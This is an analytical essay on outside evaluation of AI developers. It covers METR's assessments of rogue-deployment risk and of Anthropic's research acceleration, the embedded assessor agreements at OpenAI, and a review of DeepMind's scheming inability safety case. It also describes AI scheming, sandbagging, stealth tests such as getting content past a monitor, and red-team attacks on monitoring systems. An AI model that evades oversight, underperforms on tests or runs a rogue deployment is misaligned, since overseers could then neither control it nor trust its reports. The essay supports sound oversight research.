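Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission.

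Evaluators had usually tested one model around the time of its release. METR instead assessed whole companies, including models that only their staff could use. The companies gave METR access to these models and to monitoring information, and told it how fast they were making progress. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included non-public facts only if the companies had approved them.

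METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things an agent can do), motive (whether it might try them) and opportunity (whether it could get past the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

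The companies had no right to block this conclusion. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports for approval. This time it sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits and additions in response.

### What METR gave up to get access

METR was unusually frank about its concessions, including that a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving its own information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR was finding, and left. Readers in Milgrom and Roberts's theory assume the worst about missing evidence, but METR's readers can't do that if they don't know evidence is missing.

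Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

METR wrote that its reliance on good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

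Leaving out a weak claim is often just good editing, but an adversarial challenger would have had a reason to look for stronger evidence for it. A regulator might well want to know which of the four companies was doing worst. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Access to unreleased models, which donors can't provide, seems to constrain invited evaluators more than money does. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

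### Reading a report, testing a model and looking inside the company

METR had also criticised Anthropic directly that spring. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

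METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence, including its own tests. If it had seen only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR's access varied a lot later that year. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests over ten working days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

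Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. It is a fairly light review based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Different kinds of evaluation can catch different mistakes. Someone who reads a company's report can find gaps in the argument but has to take most of the facts on trust. Someone who tests the model can check some of those facts. To find out whether the company left something out, an evaluator needs to look at internal records and talk to staff.

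METR has also done work that was adversarial in almost every respect. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Their task was to show that a safeguard was inadequate, but they could do it only because the company had agreed.

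### How fast Anthropic was speeding up

In its most thorough investigation, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves people less time to notice and fix dangers. The work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

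They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

One measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

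METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the overall pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

METR could also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

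METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. A challenger who could win only by proving the sentence false might have lost. An outsider without the private version couldn't have known how close the company's own estimate was to 2.

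Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. So it didn't concede METR's point about the July models, and it may have been planning the announcement anyway.

The review is good evidence that an invited evaluator will contradict its host in public. But it was an easier case than it looks, because METR's finding supported what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already saying. In September he had warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. METR also agreed with Anthropic in both research reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low, so the reviews don't show how Anthropic would treat an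 evaluator who concluded that one of its models was too dangerous to use.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

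Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the company has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing it would help competitors do the same and worsen the problem that METR was investigating. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such methods secret, and nobody outside the arrangement can tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A second opinion would be most useful when evidence is this ambiguous. Lander could read the films himself in *Castro* and disagree with Lifecodes, but someone who doubts METR's reading of the redacted evidence can't redo the analysis. A protective order like the ones in the DNA software cases could let a second team see the same material without making it public.

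Anthropic could have vetoed the entire October review but removed nothing from it, probably because reviewers who read only a risk report have few secrets to reveal. Better access for reviewers gives the company more to redact, so a right of access may not help the public much without some limit on redaction.

Access also doesn't guarantee a good test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's confidence interval describes the uncertainty in one measurement, not the error rate of METR's judgments about risk. An evaluator with excellent access could still have a high error rate.

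### The agreements of October and November

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show this information to evaluators, who could then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, though those examiners have legal powers and METR has only an agreement with Anthropic.

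On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
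|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Varies. Apollo: selected models and training records. METR: one large training run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected safety tests. Goodfire: the internal workings of models |
| Choice of questions | METR has published the questions it thinks need answering | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor. METR sets its own priorities within the selected training run |
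| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None for METR or Transluce. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Delay or veto | No veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Staff interviews | About fifteen during the eleven-week assessment | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |

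Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised the missing veto, which is a real improvement on METR's earlier terms.

The agreements at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals.

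The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. METR's pilot was about models that companies use internally, and the public might need to know about a problem in one of them. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a warning, but the public would have to trust that it had done so.

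Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to talk to staff who weren't on the approved list.

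The remark about blind spots seems right, because an evaluator can request a document only if she knows or guesses that it exists. The subpostmasters knew to ask for Fujitsu's error log, and it still took them more than a year to get it.

Delays in publication are easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often accept such a delay so that attackers can't use a flaw before it is fixed. The delay works badly when the public is relying on the claim in the meantime, such as an assurance that a model is safe to use.

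Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He still welcomed the extra help and thought OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four credible partners, but he also thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

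### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the closest of these to a test of specific safety claims. OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists four of them:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The company could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

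Subversion here means a model trying to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the systems that control them. These claims are specific enough to disprove; a single clear attempt at subversion, for example, would refute the third.

Confirming the third claim is much harder. Suppose one in a million internal sessions contains an attempt. If Apollo read 100,000 sessions chosen at random and recognised every attempt, it would still have about a 90 percent chance of finding none. The fourth claim has a different problem. Measuring how often a monitor catches models reasoning about subversion requires examples in which they are known to be doing so.

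Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly what it could and couldn't do. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for something to be removed simply because a finding is unfavourable.

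Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. It also gives OpenAI a reason to answer, since a public refusal would look bad. But how bad depends on what Apollo can say about the fact in question. Readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about monitoring," but they would be alarmed to read that OpenAI had declined to confirm that a monitor was switched off for a week.

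By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports that Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

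OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). It had promised selected models, training data, monitoring systems and contact with researchers for the first of two stages, so it may think the rest was always meant to come later. But if Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo can do little to check the third claim, because records of one part of one model's training can't show what models did during internal use.

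### Who settles a disagreement

Apollo's right to complain in public has already been useful, since outsiders learned about the dispute within weeks, but that right doesn't oblige anyone to resolve the dispute.

Transluce has negotiated a way to escalate disagreements with OpenAI, first to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee is separate from OpenAI's management, which is better than letting the people under assessment decide. But it is still part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce doesn't mention any requirement that the committee publish its reasons or delay a release while it decides.

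Evaluators and companies have started to publish the conditions they think an assessment should meet. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under. Anthropic lists expertise and independence among its conditions, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. After its pilot, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

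Documenting the terms would have helped with Second Sight, whose readers didn't know how many of the Post Office's changes it had accepted. But a company can refuse access and still meet a disclosure standard by saying so. A challenger with standing could also ask someone to overrule the refusal.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to speak honestly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous AI systems. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo.

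Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, responded to several accusations:

| Accusation | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|
| They leaked information to a news outlet, The Information, about model designs that would be harder to monitor | They didn't, they don't know who did, and the story damaged their own work |
| Korbak and Balesni dealt improperly with outside organisations | This was part of their jobs. Korbak followed policies that OpenAI was still developing, and Balesni consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
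| Wang had access to an executive's email | She had permission, for recruiting. She asked IT to remove the access, IT failed to do so, and she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
| They shared a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised this with them |

The company also has a reasonable case. A developer that lets outsiders see its secrets needs its staff to respect limits on what they share, and its competitors would pay a lot for some of this information. The researchers confirm in their letter that Balesni sent material outside the company and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. OpenAI could honestly have regarded these as breaches even if the researchers believed they were following the rules. Judging between them would require seeing the policies in force at the time and what the researchers shared.

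The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that what seemed normal one month appeared to be grounds for firing the next. An employee in that position might avoid an evaluator or tell her only what the company has already approved.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI included METR among its four assessors in November, so it did not end that work. The fear about access was closer to correct, since most of the agreements fell far short of Altman's pledge. The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees could work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's list of pre-approved staff is fairly clear, but it is much more restrictive than the open collaboration the researchers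 were defending.

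## What an outside review found in Google DeepMind's safety case

Six people reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in early 2026. They could do this without an invitation because DeepMind had published it, whereas METR and Apollo could examine only what the AI companies let them see. The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy. They took this approach from safety engineering, where it counteracts the authors' tendency to look for evidence that they are right.

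### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, almost certainly couldn't do severe harm by scheming, even if it had such goals. This kind of argument, called an inability case, avoids the harder task of showing that a model's goals are good.

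The argument has two premises:

- To do severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth as good as the best humans' and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it can work out and use facts about where and how it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

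For the second, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of them. In one, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In the other, a setting limits how much text the model can write at once, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

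If a model really needs both abilities, lacking either one makes it safe in this respect, so DeepMind's conclusion can hold even if one of its findings is wrong. Suppose each finding, "not stealthy enough" and "not aware enough", has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 percent. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests could cause both errors at once, and then that chance would be closer to 10 percent.

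### Six people, one day a week

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, estimate that the review took about four person-months, with six reviewers each working roughly one day a week for three months. The reviewers relied on published documents and a clarification from DeepMind of what its main claim meant. They also had some contact with DeepMind near the end, when it could comment on a draft. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed took a little over six person-months and used internal data and staff interviews.

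The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Two of them then each took one branch of the argument, checked every inference in it, and criticised the other's work. The team also listed ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the test results, and built three counter-cases.

Much of this may be possible with less effort. The reviewers, especially those with experience of AI and safety engineering, noticed many of the problems on first reading, even though this was the first safety case for some of the six. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for what was missing, instead of spending part of their time reconstructing it.

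Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-developed Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Some of their complaints are that DeepMind's diagram didn't follow the method's conventions. These complaints matter less than the gaps in the reasoning.

### What the tests showed

For each claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They thought numbers would be too subjective, so they gave verbal grades:

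| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on these tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak support | Weak support |

An invented example shows what "weak" might mean. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail the tests 95 percent of the time, and a model with a form of awareness that the tests don't cover would fail 70 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing a failure, raise the chance that the model lacks awareness from 50 percent to only about 58 percent.

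The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven for awareness, because nine of them require the model to realise that it can't finish without changing a configuration file. A model might fail the tests because it is bad at using tools. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, while a working agent with a memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks.

The reviewers gave much weight to only two of the five stealth tests. In one, the model has to hide evidence of its actions, and in the other it has to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. In a third test, models try to steer people towards bad decisions, and in DeepMind's own results they succeeded undetected 35 to 56 percent of the time. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth, but the success rate is still not reassuring.

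DeepMind had few human scores to compare the model with, and it warned readers to treat them with caution. A follow-up published that August, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), notes that the comparison with humans gave the opposite result on two of the five stealth tasks.

### The three counter-cases

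The reviewers tried to show only that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion, as Castro's lawyers had done with Lifecodes' match. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the model will cause a disaster.

**The tests can't support the claim.** This counter-case combines six objections, and the reviewers considered any one of them sufficient if it was strong enough. The most convincing is that the tests are narrow, which anyone can check because DeepMind released them. Another is that the model might have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility and did nothing to rule it out. It should at least have looked for sandbagging, but the reviewers also objected that there was no "proof" of its absence, and it is hard to see how any developer could provide one.

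The reviewers also argued that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing from the outside can't establish. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. Google later gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at these tests, and even if the model had failed all 50, its true success rate could still be nearly 6 percent. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone for the most dangerous systems, but it applies to every inability case of this kind, so it doesn't help much in judging DeepMind's.

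**Human oversight may not work on AI.** I think this is the strongest of the three findings. DeepMind's requirement that a model be as stealthy as the best humans depends on AI being overseen at least as well as employees are. DeepMind never described that oversight in practical terms, such as who reviews the model's work or how quickly they can stop it. AI can also work faster than people and produce more than they can read. DeepMind had raised several of these problems itself but left them unresolved.

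The reviewers added that a model might need less stealth or awareness than DeepMind assumed, because its surroundings could partly make up for a lack of either. For example, a prompt might contain information the model would otherwise have to discover, and a series of individually harmless actions might add up to a harmful one.

Aviation and nuclear regulators look at how a company makes and changes its products, as well as the products themselves. The reviewers also wanted evidence that DeepMind controlled updates to the model, protected its testing software from interference, had people with the authority to stop a release, and maintained a good safety culture. The missing evidence about updates is a real gap, since a result for one version may not hold for the next. The other omissions mainly show that DeepMind left these things out of a research paper, and Google may have had good procedures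 that the paper didn't mention.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers countered it mainly with two accidents, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

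DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss of less than $500 million doesn't meet their own standard.

The CrowdStrike outage refutes the sentence as written, but whether it refutes DeepMind's argument depends on what DeepMind meant. The diagram's main claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of the text is about scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad version on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An accident is a fair counter-example to that assumption.

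The accident is weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, because we hear about only the few accidents that got through, while a saboteur would have to pick in advance an error that would get through. A saboteur could still submit the same faulty update and call it a mistake, and checks that missed the honest error would probably miss the copy.

Suppose a company's checks stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous changes. If its staff make 10,000 such changes by mistake each year, about ten will still cause accidents. A saboteur who gets caught after five attempts has about a 0.5 percent chance of success. An AI agent whose failed attempts all looked like ordinary bugs might make 1,000 attempts, which would give it a 63 percent chance. So although the accidents don't show that a saboteur could succeed without stealth, they suggest that a model with many chances might need much less of it than the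 best humans have. DeepMind had listed this possibility among the weaknesses of its own case.

The reviewers mention a better example only in an appendix. At the French bank Société Générale, a trader hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank almost €5 billion in 2008. He acted deliberately, and the loss was far above the threshold. DeepMind could reply that the trader must have been exceptionally good at hiding things, which would be hard to disprove because DeepMind never defined "top human-level" stealth.

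### An assumption that nobody could measure

The follow-up tested whether somebody else could use DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wanted to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for its robots, which share workspaces with people.

DeepMind's case was little help to RobotCorp, which wanted to avoid losses of $10 million, not the $1 billion the case considered. RobotCorp would also get the model without the Google oversight that the case relied on. Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's "inability" case was arguably a control case, one in which safety depends on the precautions around the model. The original reviewers had noticed this on first reading but hadn't developed the point.

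The reviewers dropped DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because it contained nothing anyone could measure, so no one could ask for an error rate. They instead required RobotCorp's checks to catch a stated share of harmful code changes planted as a test, without too many false alarms.

Their own case was far from finished, however. They hadn't gathered any evidence for the new checks, and they didn't show how they arrived at their overall target, a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. When they compared the case with British guidance on human insiders, they realised they hadn't considered an AI influencing employees or helping a malicious one. They ended up asking whether RobotCorp should keep investing in safety controls rather than whether it should deploy the agent.

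### What the reviewers couldn't find out

DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. They also couldn't tell whether the claim was about the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. They drew up their own description of a deployed system, with eleven components. In their view, DeepMind had tested only one, the language model.

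The reviewers found no systematic hazard analysis, no estimate of the remaining risk, and no records showing that oversight worked. From outside, they couldn't tell whether DeepMind hadn't done this work or hadn't published it. An evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could have asked DeepMind. The reviewers recommend that developers say when further evidence exists and show it to trusted outsiders under controlled conditions.

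DeepMind had released its tests and the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers don't describe rerunning any of the tests. A few trials that gave the model better tools or a longer memory might have shown whether the reviewers' doubts about the results mattered in practice.

### Research paper or release decision

The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a release decision, though they weren't sure DeepMind had used it for one. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised, so the model was already public when the safety case appeared. The model card Google later published cites the case. But in September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". If the paper was only research, it is unfair to fault it for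 lacking the documentation expected for an aircraft.

Google used the disputed argument to discount a warning about Gemini 3 Pro before releasing the model in November 2025. Outside testers had found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The model had passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google made that judgment without having set a formal standard for acceptable misalignment risk.

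The review was also late. DeepMind had said its safety case should hold for immediate successors released within four months, but the reviewers published eleven months after the case appeared. Even a three-month review that started the day the case was published would have used up most of those four months.

### What Google changed

The published review doesn't include a reply from DeepMind, and in August Barrett and colleagues still listed many of the objections as open. Google revised its approach on April 17, 2026, ten days before the review's date, so it can't have been responding to the published version, though DeepMind may have seen the draft by then.

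Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if Google can't rule out that, without further precautions, the model could significantly undermine human control. Stealth here means the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds like a lower bar than matching the best humans, although Google had already used that wording in its Gemini 3 Pro report. After a model reaches the threshold, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. Those assessments may consider whether the model tends to misbehave, a factor the reviewers had noted was missing from the original case.

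A model that stays below all of Google's thresholds automatically counts as an acceptable risk. Because a lack of capability is now an official reason for releasing a model, the quality of the tests matters more than it did in 2025. But Google requires a safety case only for its higher, "critical" thresholds, and the stealth threshold isn't one of them. A model could become stealthy enough to cross it without Google having to write the kind of document that the reviewers examined.

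Google has since added precautions that don't depend on inability. Google DeepMind says it monitors the reasoning and actions of a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, and stops it when necessary. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, so later challengers will probably spend more time examining whether such monitoring works.

The reviewers worried that publishing criticism would discourage companies from sharing their safety cases. They praised DeepMind's openness and recommended that companies, rather than named employees, sign safety cases, because criticism is uncomfortable to give and receive. The worry is reasonable, because DeepMind had explained its argument and the argument's weaknesses more clearly than most developers do, and it could have avoided the review by publishing less.

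## How often AI auditors miss a planted flaw

DeepMind's reviewers judged its tests to be weak evidence, but they couldn't calculate how weak because nobody knew how often such tests miss a model that can scheme.

A known-answer study could measure how often auditors miss a flaw, but the organisers would need a model they knew to be dangerous, which usually means training a flaw into one on purpose. Several groups have done this since 2025 and asked auditors to find the flaw. By then, a crime laboratory in Houston had spent years planting fake evidence among its real cases as a test, and had run into many of the same difficulties.

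### Fake cases in a crime laboratory

Accredited crime laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts know when they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said this was true of every other laboratory in the country. Knowing about the test probably makes the results look better than they should. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, both false positives and false negatives, on disguised tests than on declared ones.

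The Houston laboratory, which works mostly for the city's police but is independent of them, started planting test cases disguised as real ones in September 2015. Staff in a separate quality division invent a suspect, pick an address from an online map and get a case number from the police records system. For a drink-driving case, they put blood with a known alcohol concentration into a standard police kit. The kit reaches an analyst along with real cases. By 2018 the laboratory aimed to plant about one test case for every 20 real ones.

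By the end of that year, analysts had completed 901 planted cases and recognised 51 of them as fakes. The laboratory rated every result satisfactory. Some of the forms were too neat to pass for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner correctly suspected a test because she thought the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Analysts get a Starbucks gift card for spotting a fake and pay $1 for a wrong guess, so the laboratory probably hears about most of the fakes they notice.

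"Satisfactory" is a generous standard, however. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations in 51 planted firearms cases. But the laboratory also accepted "inconclusive" when the marks were poor enough to justify it. Examiners gave that answer for 119 of the 386 comparisons that matched and 106 of the 143 that didn't, so they gave a definite answer for only 37 non-matching comparisons. Those 37 weren't independent, but even if they had been, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 8 percent.

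Disguised cases can also reveal faults that a declared test would miss. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley reviewed 376 fingerprints from planted cases in Houston and found no false matches. But examiners reported no match for 41 percent of the prints, although the right person was in the database, partly because the search software often failed to list that person among its top ten candidates. An examiner given only two prints to compare would not have encountered this problem.

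The laboratory also hid the first firearms examiner's conclusion from the second in 40 cases, and the two initially disagreed in eight, all of which they resolved by discussion. Hamby, the prosecution's expert in *Abruquah*, had never heard of such a disagreement in ordinary casework.

Sometimes the organisers had the wrong answer. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, and the quality division had contaminated the sample.

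*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that the programme will eventually produce an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory practises it. That would be more useful to a court than an average over anonymous volunteers. The programme is also fairly cheap to supply. The blood tubes cost about $29,000 in 2018 and the firearms cases needed no new supplies, though Hundl and colleagues suggest assigning at least two full-time staff.

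### What auditors found in AI models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model trained to pursue a concealed aim. The aim involved reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend. Three teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had less access than the others, but with only four teams it is hard to tell whether access, skill or luck explains the result.

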